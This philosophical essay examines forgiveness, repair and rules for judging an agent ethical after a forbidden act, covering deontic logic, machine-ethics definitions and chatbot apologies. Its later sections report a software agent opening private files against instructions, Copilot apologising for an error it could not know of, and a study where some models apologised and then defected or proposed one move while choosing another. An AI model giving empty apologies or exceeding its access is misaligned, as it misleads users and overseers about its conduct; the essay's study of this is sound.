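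If the victim is dead, relatives can forgive only some of what happened. The widow of the man killed by the drunk driver can forgive the driver for what he did to her, but it is doubtful that she can also forgive him on her husband's behalf, since she may not know what her husband would have wanted and his brother may disagree with her. In his laws of repentance, Maimonides tells a wrongdoer whose victim has died to bring ten people to the grave, confess there, and pay the heirs whatever he owed. This settles the debt and makes the admission public, but the one person who could certainly have forgiven him is dead. On Swinburne's account, it is hard to see how the driver could complete the process. Radzik's account is more hopeful, because the widow and the neighbours can still come to trust him.

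A living victim may refuse to forgive. Suppose the treasurer has apologised, repaid the money and behaved honestly for twenty years, but one member still won't forgive her. Griswold would say he ought to forgive her, whereas Allais would say he is entitled to refuse. Both could agree that he can't keep adding to what she owes. A creditor can choose whether to cancel a debt, but the debtor can also end it by paying. If the member demands another 1,000 every spring, she can decline, just as Smith says an offender doesn't have to meet excessive demands.

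According to Maimonides, a wrongdoer should normally ask for forgiveness three times, bringing three companions each time, and after that the fault lies with the person who refuses. The number of requests is arbitrary, but without some limit the most vindictive victims would have the most power over the people who wronged them.

*On Forgiving and Forgiveness*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, points out that refusing to forgive an atrocity can express a moral stance and be a powerful way to resist wrongdoing, so a person who refuses is not necessarily vindictive.

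Margaret Holmgren suggests that a wrongdoer can forgive herself if she has repented, apologised and fully compensated a victim who wrongly refuses to forgive her. This would spare the treasurer lifelong guilt over one member's refusal. The danger is that she would decide for herself that she had done enough and that he was being unreasonable.

Victims can also forgive too easily, because they are afraid of the wrongdoer or think they deserved what happened. By Hieronymi's test, people who think they deserved it have not forgiven anyone, because they no longer believe they deserved better. Other quick forgiveness is genuine, as when parents forgive a child at once. If a member tells the treasurer on the first evening that she needn't make anything up to him, he may have released her from what she owed him personally, but he hasn't released her from what she owes the other members. If she is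 really sorry, she will probably want to make it up to him anyway.

A wrongdoer might count on this generosity in advance. In a prayer that some Jews say just before Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, the speaker forgives almost everyone who has wronged him. One exception is anyone who harmed him thinking, "I can harm him because he will forgive me." A treasurer who chose her club because its members were soft-hearted would fall under this exception.

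### Whether outsiders may go on judging

P. F. Strawson distinguished victims' resentment from the indignation of others who learn about the wrong. The members can give up their own resentment, but it is not obvious that they can give up anyone else's indignation. An outsider who is angry only on their behalf has less reason to be angry once they have forgiven the treasurer, and he is interfering if he keeps demanding apologies for them.

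Outsiders can also have their own reasons to hold an act against someone whose victim has forgiven him. If a woman forgives a violent husband who has not changed, his next girlfriend would be foolish to disregard his violence. Courts can generally punish an offender whose victim has forgiven him, partly because they have other people to protect. Philosophers disagree about whether victims themselves can forgive someone and go on punishing him, but a victim's forgiveness doesn't make the offender less dangerous to others.

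The members' forgiveness can still be evidence about the treasurer. It is good evidence of her character if they forgave her because they had watched her behave honestly for years, but it reflects their own disposition if they forgive everyone. If a second club were considering her as its treasurer and asked for a reference, the members could truthfully reply that they forgave her long ago but would never trust her with their money again.

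## Choosing a rule for calling an agent ethical after a forbidden act

A second club considering the treasurer for a post can find out that she stole 1,000, repaid it and has behaved well since, but it still has to decide whether someone with that record is ethical. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about this because they apply different rules. Logicians have worked on part of the problem since the 1960s, when they tried to explain how someone who has already broken a duty can still do better or worse.

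### Duties that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies because someone has broken another obligation. The treasurer's duty to repay the club is an example, since she would have nothing to repay if she had left the fund alone. The best-known puzzle about these obligations comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1963), who gave four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
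2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Jones has let his neighbours down, and he would make things worse by telling them to expect him.

Standard deontic logic, the system that most textbooks start with, can't represent this. Let O(p) mean "it ought to be that p", let g mean that Jones goes, and let t mean that he tells his neighbours he is coming. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the natural translation is:

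1. O(g)
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O(¬t)
4. ¬g

Lines 1 and 2 imply O(t), that Jones ought to tell them, while lines 3 and 4 imply O(¬t), that he ought not to. But standard deontic logic has an axiom that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it, so these four ordinary sentences lead to a contradiction.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the same derivation for a broken promise and explains why the quick fixes fail. One fix is to rewrite line 2 as g → O(t). In this logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so the new line follows from the bare fact that Jones stays at home, but so does the claim that if he goes, he ought to burn their house down. Another fix is to rewrite line 3 as O(¬g → ¬t). But both this and O(¬g → t) follow from O(g) alone, so the logic gives the right thing to do after a breach and its opposite the same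 status. Dropping the axiom doesn't help either, because in systems of this type a single conflict between obligations implies that everything is obligatory.

Another problem is what logicians call the pragmatic oddity. Suppose the treasurer ought not to take the money, and ought to confess because she has taken it. Standard deontic logic lets us join the two obligations and reach a conclusion nobody accepts, that she ought both to leave the money alone and to confess to taking it.

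José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) avoid the contradiction by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the treasurer leaves the fund alone and has nothing to confess, but as things stand she ought to confess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that the obligations just apply at different times. This fits the treasurer, who ought to have left the money alone in March and ought to repay it in April, but it doesn't fit every case. If the rules of a holiday village forbid fences and also require any fence to be white, both rules apply to a brown fence at the same time.

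Many philosophers now use ordering semantics, which ranks possible situations from better to worse. After a breach, someone ought to do whatever they do in the best situations that include the breach. Most of these philosophers think this solves Chisholm's puzzle, but Won, in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, argues that the approach still has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Grades of compliance

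*Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) is more helpful to a judge who wants to know what repair achieves, because it puts an obligation and its remedy into a single norm. A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and that, if the agent fails to do A, B is the reparation. The treasurer's norm could be "leave the fund alone ⊗ repay it with interest". The order matters because A is always preferable to B. A longer chain could add that if she fails to repay the money on time, she has to repay it with a penalty.

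If one norm in a code requires A and another requires B when A fails, the logic combines them into A ⊗ B. It then sorts situations into three grades.

- A situation is *ideal* with respect to a norm if nobody has broken its primary obligation.
- It is *sub-ideal* if someone has broken the primary obligation but carried out a reparation.
- It is *non-ideal* if someone has broken the primary obligation and every reparation has failed too.

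A compensated breach is therefore sub-ideal, and it still counts as a breach. Governatori and Rotolo think it would be odd if breaking an obligation cancelled it. The rule against taking the club's money applies to the treasurer in April just as it did in February, and her repayment in May doesn't turn the theft into compliance. Under a code of many norms, one unrepaired breach makes the situation non-ideal, even if the agent has kept all the others.

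This is a helpful way to describe the treasurer, and the logic it needs is not very exotic. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) shows that a substantial part of the system translates into classical modal logic. But the grades are limited, because the symbol ⊗ shows which option is preferable but not whether the other one is a price or a penalty. Governatori and Rotolo suggest that someone subject to a norm can read it as "do this or face a sanction", and that even the second option can be acceptable, as an exception. The parents who paid 10 shekels to be late seem to have read their fine similarly.

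The grades also ignore how serious a breach is. Under Chisholm's sentences, if Jones stays at home, he should not tell his neighbours he is coming. The sentences include no such backup duty for the case where he goes but forgets to tell them. By the definitions above, Jones is therefore only sub-ideal if he stays at home and keeps quiet, but non-ideal if he turns up unannounced and helps. His neighbours would presumably rank the two the other way round.

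Lawyers may not mind this, since they often need to know only whether a case is closed. Governatori and Rotolo (2019) write in *Time and compensation mechanisms in checking legal compliance* that, in many cases, carrying out a reparation still leaves a legally acceptable situation. But a situation can be acceptable even if the agent who brought it about is not, so we also need a rule for judging agents.

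### What machine ethicists call an ethical agent

Some machine designers define an ethical agent in a way that comes close to requiring a clean record. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), the principle "Do No Harm" makes any action that causes harm unethical. One way to build this principle into a machine is to bar every such action. But the paper notes that harm is sometimes inevitable, and that the principle then gives no guidance. A rule about forbidden acts avoids some of this difficulty. The backpacker harmed the cabin's owner when she broke his window, but she did nothing forbidden, so her record is still clean.

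van Leeuwen and Wiedermann ask whether a robot will *always* act ethically. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, make the standard more precise. They describe each possible history of a robot as an endless stream of situations and responses, and say that a robot has a property only if every stream it could generate has it. This is stricter than a clean record. A robot that has never done anything forbidden fails if it would do so in some situation that it could encounter but hasn't. Their definition doesn't say which property to choose, though, so a judge could also require that every forbidden act in every stream is followed by repair.

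Other definitions concern what a machine can do. The philosopher James Moor distinguished machines that merely have ethical effects, machines whose design keeps them from acting unethically, machines that reason with explicit ethical premises, and full ethical agents, which can also justify their judgements. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) criticises him for never defining a moral agent, which leaves room to argue about whether an autopilot is one. The classification also leaves out the machine's record, so a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics could do something terrible and stay in the same class.

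Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, accept that an agent can do wrong and still count as ethical. On their account, an implicit ethical agent can't violate what people expect of it, so a toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned rather than attempted murder. An explicit ethical agent relies on its own judgement, so nobody can guarantee what it will do. They imagine a robotic floor cleaner that weighs the consequences of its actions and generally avoids pushing toddlers down the stairs. If it pushes one without a good excuse, it has done wrong, but it can still count as explicitly ethical if it engages in genuine ethical considerations.

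"Explicitly ethical" here describes how a machine makes decisions and isn't a compliment to the floor cleaner. Similarly, a human utilitarian who always miscalculates is still a utilitarian. A parent who asks whether the floor cleaner is ethical is not asking how it makes decisions.

None of these definitions settles how later compensation affects whether the agent counts as ethical, and machine ethicists don't seem to have a standard answer. The four rules below are reconstructed from these definitions and from the ways people judge one another.

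### Four rules and one record

Let f mean that the agent does a forbidden act, and r that it completes adequate repair. Time passes in numbered steps.

- **Clean-record rule:** always not f.
- **Repair rule:** always, if f then eventually r. A version with a deadline replaces "eventually" with "within k steps".
- **Balance rule:** at the time of judgement, the good and repair to the agent's credit at least equal the harm it has done.
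- **Present-character rule:** at the time of judgement, the agent's dispositions are good, whatever it did before.

The words "always" and "eventually" come from temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) uses related temporal constraints for agents that check their own behaviour while they run. The balance rule also needs amounts, and the present-character rule needs facts about the agent that its record may not include.

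Suppose an agent does a forbidden act at step 3 that causes 100 units of harm. It repairs 60 units at step 7 and the other 40 at step 9. It does nothing else that matters, and repair is adequate only when it covers all 100 units.

| Rule | Steps 1–2 | Steps 3–6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Repair, no deadline | Pass | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Pass |
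| Repair within 5 steps | Pass | Undecided | Undecided | Fail | Fail |
| Repair within 6 steps | Pass | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Pass |
| Balance | Pass (0) | Fail (−100) | Fail (−40) | Fail (−40) | Pass (0) |
| Present character | Not settled by the record | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

With k = 5, the deadline is step 8, when 40 of the harm is still outstanding. With k = 6, it is step 9, and the agent finishes just in time. The agent is the same in both rows, so the choice of k needs a good reason, such as the owner's need for the money.

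The formula for the repair rule has a loophole. Suppose the treasurer steals 1,000 in March and another 1,000 in April, then repays 1,000 in May. This satisfies the rule as written, because the May repayment comes after both thefts. A judge has to number the acts and require a separate repair for each, or at least check that the total repaid equals the total stolen.

The formula is also true of an agent that never does anything forbidden, since such an agent has nothing to repair. It gives the same result for an honest treasurer and for one who stole and repaid, although Governatori and Rotolo's grades distinguish them. Governatori argues more generally that temporal logic isn't suitable for modelling real norms, because it either misses parts of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the law. The formulas are still a good way to make the rules precise, as long as nobody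 takes passing the repair rule to mean that the agent did nothing wrong.

### Requiring a clean record

Under the clean-record rule, an agent can't make up for a forbidden act with compensation or regret, so the judge doesn't have to decide how much repair is enough or whether the agent is sorry. An agent that plans to offend and compensate afterwards fails as soon as it offends. The rule also suits cases where people want a guarantee. For example, someone buying a toaster wants one that never electrocutes anybody, even if the manufacturer compensates victims promptly.

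For agents that make their own choices, the rule has an obvious fault because it treats one forbidden act the same as a hundred. The treasurer fails after her first theft, and her classification stays the same even if she steals from the fund every month for the next eight years. An agent that cares about being classified as ethical has a strong reason to avoid its first forbidden act, but the rule gives it no reason to avoid a second or to repair the first.

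The rule also favours agents that have made few decisions. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something forbidden with each decision. Its chance of a clean record is 99% after 100 decisions but only about 37% after 10,000, though it is equally reliable throughout. A judge who used the rule to compare a new treasurer with one who had served for forty years would partly be measuring how long each had been in the job.

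Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's requirement about every possible stream removes this advantage, since a new agent has to meet it too. But almost everyone would do something forbidden in some situation they might encounter. The requirement would therefore classify nearly everyone as unethical, so it wouldn't help a club choose a treasurer.

A defender of the clean-record rule could reply that "ethical" should set a high standard, and that we can call the treasurer "reformed" instead. This is coherent, but the second club would then have to decide whether to trust a reformed treasurer as much as an ethical one, and the rule can't help with that decision.

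### Requiring repair

The repair rule gives an agent a reason to put things right and, if there is a deadline, to do it soon. It also takes account of the victims, since an agent can't be judged ethical while it ignores what it owes them.

Its main weakness is that an agent can keep offending as long as it makes up for each offense. If the agent in the table does another forbidden act at step 10 and repairs it by step 16, then offends again at step 17, it still meets the six-step deadline every time. The bully who compensates his victim after each attack would pass too. We could prevent this by adding to r a requirement that the agent never offend again, as Smith does for a categorical apology. But then the rule would allow only one lapse, and it would judge an agent with two lapses the same as an agent with a hundred.

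A less drastic rule would limit how often an agent may offend, for example to one repaired act in ten years. However, an agent that knew the limit could plan to use its allowance, like an employee who makes sure to take all of her sick days. Counting the bully's attacks is also only an indirect way to detect his lack of respect for the other person's rights.

Without a deadline, an agent can also put off repair forever. If the treasurer only has to repay the club eventually, then as long as she is alive, the judge can't say that she has broken the rule, only that she hasn't yet satisfied it. A deadline solves this, but the judge has to choose one, and a short deadline is hard on agents who do everything they can. A treasurer on a low income might need three years to repay what a rich one could repay the same afternoon.

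It is also hard to say when repair is adequate. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines what a software agent should do after causing harm on a computer. It treats recovery as choosing both a safe state and a way to reach it. In its example, malware is using the computer to send traffic for a botnet (a network of machines an attacker controls). The agent could disconnect the computer from the network and stop the malware, which is quick. It could undo a browser update and run a virus scan, or restore the whole system from a backup. The most thorough option is to wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change all the passwords and check whether the attacker has reached other computers.

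These options differ in how long they take, how much they disrupt the user's work and how likely they are to leave something behind, and a simple r doesn't capture those differences. The paper labels each state of the computer as harmful or safe and assumes that a separate classifier supplies the labels. That is a sensible way to study recovery on its own, but a computer can be safe again while somebody still has a claim. If the botnet had attacked a hospital's website, reinstalling the operating system would do nothing for the hospital. A judge who applies the repair rule has to ask whether the agent has cleaned up and also what it owes to each person it wronged.

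### Keeping a balance

Under the balance rule, amounts matter. Each payment brings an agent closer to passing, so one that has repaired 60 out of 100 is closer than one that has repaired nothing. A theft of 1,000 counts a hundred times as much as a theft of 10. People often seem to think this way when they say that someone has done more good than harm.

But an agent can build up credit before a forbidden act. Suppose the agent in the table had done 100 worth of good at step 2. Its balance after the forbidden act would be zero, so it would pass at step 3 without repairing anything. Similarly, a treasurer whose unpaid work had saved the club 5,000 could steal 1,000 and still be in credit. The members could rightly object that she had volunteered the work and they had never agreed to pay her for it.

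A stricter version counts only repair made to the victims after the act. This closes the loophole, as well as the one used in moral offsetting, where the good goes to other people. But it also removes most of what made the balance rule different, leaving a repair rule that counts partial repair.

The rule also requires putting a number on everything. The intruder who naps in your bed and leaves no trace has caused no harm, so his balance is zero and he passes immediately, although he has wronged you. The lorry driver who killed a child through no fault of his own has an enormous harm counted against him. A judge can fix the driver's case by counting only harm from forbidden acts, and the intruder's case by counting wrongs as well as harms. But then she has to decide how many units a betrayal of trust is worth, and it is hard to see how she could do that without first deciding how bad she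 thinks the agent is.

### Judging present character

People often ask whether someone is ethical because they want to know how she will behave now, and the present-character rule fits that purpose. Under this rule, the record in the table doesn't settle whether the agent is ethical, because two agents could cause the same harm at step 3 and make the same payments at steps 7 and 9 for different reasons. One might pay because it had come to care about the victim, and the other because an audit was due at step 10.

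In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) calls a trait of a machine semantic if it depends only on what the machine does, so that any two machines that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. He calls a trait syntactic if it depends at least partly on how the machine does it. Speed is syntactic, since a fast program and a slow one can give identical answers. If good character is just a matter of behaving well in every possible situation, it is semantic, though a record covers only a few of those situations. If it also requires acting for good reasons, it is syntactic, and two agents could behave alike in every situation while only one of them had it.

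The main objection to the rule is that it ignores whether victims are repaid. A thief could reform completely, keep the money and still be judged ethical. This would be unusual, because someone who has come to care about other people's property will normally want to return what she took. If the treasurer can repay the 1,000 and doesn't, that is good evidence that she hasn't reformed.

The objection is stronger when the treasurer's character is now good but she hasn't repaired the harm for another reason. She might be bankrupt, or she might have changed but forgotten the theft, or never realised that one of the members lost money because of it. On the present-character rule, she can be ethical in all of these cases while somebody still has a claim against her. I think most people would accept this for the bankrupt treasurer, provided she pays when she can, since poverty doesn't make her a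 bad person.

The rule is also hard to apply because it is difficult to tell whether someone has really changed. A judge using the clean-record rule can reach a definite answer on the day of the theft, but one who relies on character may have to wait years and still get it wrong. It is also unclear whether anyone can check a machine's dispositions.

### Combining the rules

The repair rule and the present-character rule have different weaknesses, so a natural option is to require both. An agent would then be ethical after a forbidden act if it has made adequate repair for that act and its current dispositions are good. The bully fails because he is willing to repeat the act, and a thief who claims to have reformed but keeps the money fails because she hasn't made adequate repair. The agent in the table can pass from step 9 at the earliest, and only if the judge also has reason to think its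 dispositions are good.

This combined rule handles planned compensation better than deadlines or limits on frequency do. A treasurer who set aside 1,050 before the theft meets the repair requirement on the day she hands it over. But her plan shows that she was willing to take what wasn't hers as long as she could afford it, and she fails the rule until she gives up that willingness. She can then pass, even though the payment was part of her original plan.

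The combined rule has to cover agents who can't repair what they did. If "adequate" repair means repaying the full amount, the bankrupt treasurer can never count as ethical again, however hard she tries. If it means the best repair she can manage, she can count as ethical while still owing the club 800. The second reading seems better for judging her, as long as nobody concludes that she no longer owes the money.

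The repair part of the combined rule can delay the verdict even if anyone with good dispositions will make the best repair she can, because an agent can reform before it finishes the repair. At step 5, the agent in the table might already have reformed and be raising the money. A judge could call it ethical then under the present-character rule, but would have to wait until step 9 under the combined rule. Waiting is reasonable if she can't see the agent's dispositions directly, since payment is some of the best evidence she will get. Waiting would be harder to justify if she knew for certain that the agent had reformed.

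A judge who uses this rule can also record the breach. A second club learns more from "ethical, with one repaired theft" than from "ethical", and the longer verdict preserves the difference between ideal and sub-ideal. The club may still prefer an equally good candidate who has never stolen, without thinking the treasurer is unethical today.

### Whether some acts are beyond repair

So far, the combined rule, which requires both repair and good character, applies to any forbidden act. Many people would accept it for a theft of 1,000 but not for a murder. They might want a gravity limit, above which no repair can make the agent count as ethical again. The combined rule would still apply to less serious acts.

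In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, if the reparation for breaking a norm is always the case anyway, every situation satisfies the norm, so in effect it requires nothing. A rule against theft with the reparation "or else carry on as usual" would be like this. If the reparation is impossible, the only way to satisfy the norm is to obey it. A judge who accepts very easy repair moves towards a norm that requires nothing, while a gravity limit treats the most serious acts as if their reparation were impossible.

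However, the logic has trouble with the most natural version of a gravity limit. A drunk driver who killed a man owes the widow compensation, and he would behave even worse if he refused to pay. So the code needs both "do not kill" and "if you have killed, pay the family". But the logic automatically combines these into "do not kill ⊗ pay the family", so once the driver has paid, his situation is sub-ideal, like that of a treasurer who repaid a theft. Governatori and Rotolo say that a truly categorical norm has no secondary obligations, but treating "do not kill" that way would leave the driver owing nothing, which is worse.

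The solution is to separate what an agent owes after a breach from what would make the agent count as ethical again. A judge can hold that the driver must pay and does wrong if he doesn't, but that paying isn't enough for her to call him ethical. Ordinary moral thinking doesn't require the two to be the same, but a logic with only one symbol for reparation does.

There are decent reasons for a limit. A very serious act may show something about an agent that years of good behaviour can't outweigh, especially if the agent planned it carefully. The victim may be dead, in which case the agent can't repair the most important part of the loss. And if the judge wrongly concludes that a murderer has reformed, someone else could die.

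These reasons don't clearly support a *permanent* limit on the moral verdict. The first is about evidence, which can change. If the agent really did become a different sort of person, as Leon did over five centuries, the act is weak evidence of what he is like now, whether or not he still deserves blame for it. The argument from irreparable loss would also apply to a driver who killed someone in a moment's inattention, and most people don't rule out his ever being a decent man again. The harm that mistakes could cause is a good reason to keep a murderer away from potential victims, but that is a decision about risk rather than about whether he is ethical.

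Any limit would also have to be set at an exact point, and small differences near that point would matter far too much. If the limit were harm of 1,000, a treasurer who took 1,001 could never become ethical again, although one who took 999 could. It is unclear, too, whether an act's gravity should depend on the harm, the wrong or the intention. A failed poisoning may do no harm, yet it is much graver than most thefts.

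A sliding scale seems better to me than a cut-off. The graver the act, the more repair the judge should require and the longer she should watch before she trusts the agent's dispositions. For the treasurer, repayment and a few honest years might be enough. For a murderer, the judge might reasonably want decades, and might die before seeing enough. The scale would often give the same answer as a permanent limit, but for a different reason, and it leaves room for the rare person who really has changed.

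Permanent limits make more sense for particular permissions. An airline could decide never to rehire a pilot who flew passengers while drunk, even if he has been sober for thirty years and everyone who knows him thinks he is a good man. The airline has other pilots, and it can refuse to rehire him without deciding whether he is now a good man.

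## Can an artificial agent make amends itself?

When the treasurer repays the club, she is clearly making the repair herself. The software agent's case is less clear. It reported its breach and deleted its copies of the private files, but the company that runs it paid the owner. A judge who requires an agent to repair its own forbidden acts has to decide which of these amends belong to the software agent, and whether it could ever supply the remorse and apology that are missing.

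### Regret before the act and remorse after it

Programmers can quite easily give a machine something called regret. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* adapts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure, in which an agent chooses an act by working out how each option would look afterwards. In one example, the agent can either take an apple or toss a coin for a trip to Hawaii. If it takes the apple, it will regret passing up a good chance of something much better. If it tosses the coin and loses, it will have nothing, but it won't regret the choice because the good odds make it defensible. The agent should therefore toss the coin. If every option leads to regret in some outcome, the agent picks the one that is most acceptable in its most probable outcomes.

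Hansson thought "regret" was the wrong word for this, because people often regret things they didn't do or couldn't have known were wrong. The paper therefore uses "negative retrospection", meaning that a decision looks logically flawed in hindsight. The agent only imagines looking back, and does so before acting. A treasurer who used the procedure might leave the fund alone because she couldn't later defend taking the money. If she took it anyway, the procedure could help her choose what to do next, but it would treat the theft as one more fact about her situation.

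In machine learning, "regret" usually means the gap between what an agent earned and what the best available choice would have earned. By that measure, a program that steals 1,000 when it could have stolen 1,500 has a regret of 500.

Remorse requires an agent to recognise, painfully and after the act, that it did wrong. A software agent could do part of this by recording that it opened the folder, classifying that as a breach of its instructions, and avoiding similar acts in future. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the agent feels any pain when it does this.

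How much the pain matters depends on what blame is. On Matheson's view, an agent deserves less blame once it has lost the traits that led to the act, and software could presumably lose traits without suffering. Fazeli holds instead that blameworthiness shrinks only as the agent suffers the harm it deserves, which would leave a software agent that can't suffer blameworthy forever. It seems more sensible to say that such an agent never deserved to suffer, and so was never blameworthy in Fazeli's sense.

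### Whether a chatbot can apologise

Chatbots often apologise, sometimes for events they have no information about. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe a conversation in which a user told Microsoft Copilot that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them 130 dollars. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, and asked what the topic had been.

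Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, like a bank's recorded apology for keeping you on hold. They begin with Smith's categorical apology, which chatbots plainly fail to give, but accept that a lesser apology can be genuine. Their main arguments are about what any genuine apology requires.

An apology is an act performed with words, like an umpire's call that a player is out. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots could have the beliefs about *themselves* that an apology expresses, even if they had beliefs about the world. Someone who hears another person say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, and doesn't become angry by repeating the words. A chatbot that writes "I am sorry" because people often write it has likewise only repeated the words. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, whom Magnus and colleagues cite, are less sceptical and think that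 the models behind advanced chatbots probably already have states somewhat like beliefs.

Users could pretend that a chatbot is apologising, but Magnus and colleagues argue that this normally leads only to more pretence about the chatbot. They accept that pretending a chatbot makes assertions can be useful, because a reader can learn about the world from them, just as someone can find a star by looking above Orion's belt without believing that there is a hunter in the sky. They also accept that a chatbot's apologies would carry information if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

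They also argue that chatbots aren't the right kind of moral agent. When we accept an apology, we treat the other person as able to commit to behaving better. Chatbots can't make plans or build long-term relationships, and many lose the conversation when the user closes the window. Even if a chatbot does better next time, the improvement may not come from a decision it expressed in its apology.

The point about memory is the weakest of these, because engineers can fix a lack of memory, and Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that better chatbots can already use earlier conversations. A sincere apology may not require lasting memory either. A treasurer with severe amnesia could apologise sincerely on Monday even if she would forget the theft by Tuesday, though the members would want someone else to watch the fund. The point about improvement is much stronger, because an apology is worth little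 if it has no connection to later behaviour.

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, start instead with what an apology can do. It can comfort the victim, reaffirm the standard that the offender broke, and explain what went wrong and what to expect in future. To do this, a machine has to attribute the fault to its own behaviour, explain the cause and change what it does next. If nobody has complained, it also has to detect the failure itself.

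Harland and colleagues give the example of a human server who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone. The server admits to being careless, explains about looking at the phone, replaces the book and puts the phone away. A robot waiter could do nearly all of that. The server also feels awful, which a robot may be unable to do. Harland and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what regret in an apology consists of.

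Their account still requires that whoever apologises can properly be blamed, having caused the harm while understanding and controlling its actions. Copilot's apology fails on this account too, because Copilot apologised for a mistake without establishing that it had made one.

The two accounts disagree about a machine that notices its own faults, explains them accurately and stops repeating them. Magnus and colleagues expect that chatbots may come to do some of this, but they think such a chatbot still wouldn't be taking responsibility. Researchers could test part of the disagreement by disabling whatever process in the machine registers a fault and checking whether both the apology and the improvement disappear. If the machine improves just as much with that process disabled, the apology was unconnected to the improvement.

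If both disappeared, the dispute would be about whether an apology also requires feeling, which no experiment of this kind could settle. The answer may depend on what the victim wants. The owner of the private files might want only to know what happened and whether it will happen again, which the better machine could tell them. Another victim might want the offender to feel ashamed, and the machine may not be capable of shame.

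Anyone who insists that an agent can do wrong will also find it hard to deny that it can apologise. On Hieronymi's account, an apology withdraws the threatening message of the original act. If the software agent can't mean anything by "I'm sorry", it is unclear how it could have expressed contempt for the owner by opening the folder. The owner might still have a complaint against the company, but the software agent would be more like a toaster that electrocutes someone. The ability to do wrong and the ability to apologise don't have to match exactly, since an agent might understand that files are private without being capable of remorse. But a judge who thinks that software can't mean anything at all should stop calling it unethical instead of faulting it for never apologising.

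### What four models did after apologising

It is easier to measure what a model does after apologising than whether it means the apology. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the other gets 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A second version had penalties of 2 for mutual cooperation and 8 for mutual defection, and a third had 5 and 8.

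The researchers told two copies of the same model what had happened in a first round that neither had actually played. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, politeness and repairing trust. After seeing each other's decisions, both copies chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

There were 8,640 games in total. The first 480 covered every combination of four models, four possible outcomes and three sets of penalties, ten times each. In another 7,680, the copies were also told about an invented earlier round, including who had apologised after it. In the last 480, a copy that apologised could also compensate the other by taking over some of the other copy's penalty points.

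GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely did so otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent and sometimes apologised even after both copies had cooperated. Without the invented history, it did this only when mutual cooperation carried the higher penalty. Mistral Large 3 apologised almost every time it was the wronged party, having cooperated while the other copy defected.

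Apologising carried no penalty in the first two sets of games. The table gives the approximate share of copies that cooperated after one of them had defected and apologised.

| Model | Defected alone: apologiser cooperates next | Defected alone: other copy cooperates next | Both defected: apologiser cooperates next | Both defected: other copy cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
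| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

When Claude had defected alone, an apology was a fairly good sign that it would go on to cooperate. It did so 73% of the time after apologising and 41% of the time otherwise. For Mistral, an apology could be a bad sign. After both copies had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% of the time if it didn't. In the 30 games without history where Mistral had cooperated and the other copy had defected, both copies always apologised and then defected.

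The models' stated reasons were not much help either. In the games with history, Claude's and Mistral's stated reason for apologising after defecting alone was often to repair trust. Both copies then cooperated in about 74% of those games for Claude, but only about 23% for Mistral.

Some of these apologies may have been muddled rather than dishonest. Option A meant defecting and Option B meant cooperating, but Claude sometimes proposed that both copies cooperate by choosing Option A. In another game, though, it proposed Option B and then chose Option A while the other copy cooperated. Ufeoshi and colleagues don't claim that either model was trying to deceive anyone.

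When the researchers allowed compensation, no model paid any after cooperating. The table shows the results for copies that had defected alone, with 30 games for each model. The last four columns cover only the games in which the copy paid.

| Model | Games with payment | Average payment (points) | Payer cooperates next | Other copy cooperates next | Both cooperate next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
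| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Mistral was also the only model that paid after both copies had defected. It did so in all 30 of those games, paying 2 points on average, and both copies defected again in 21 of them.

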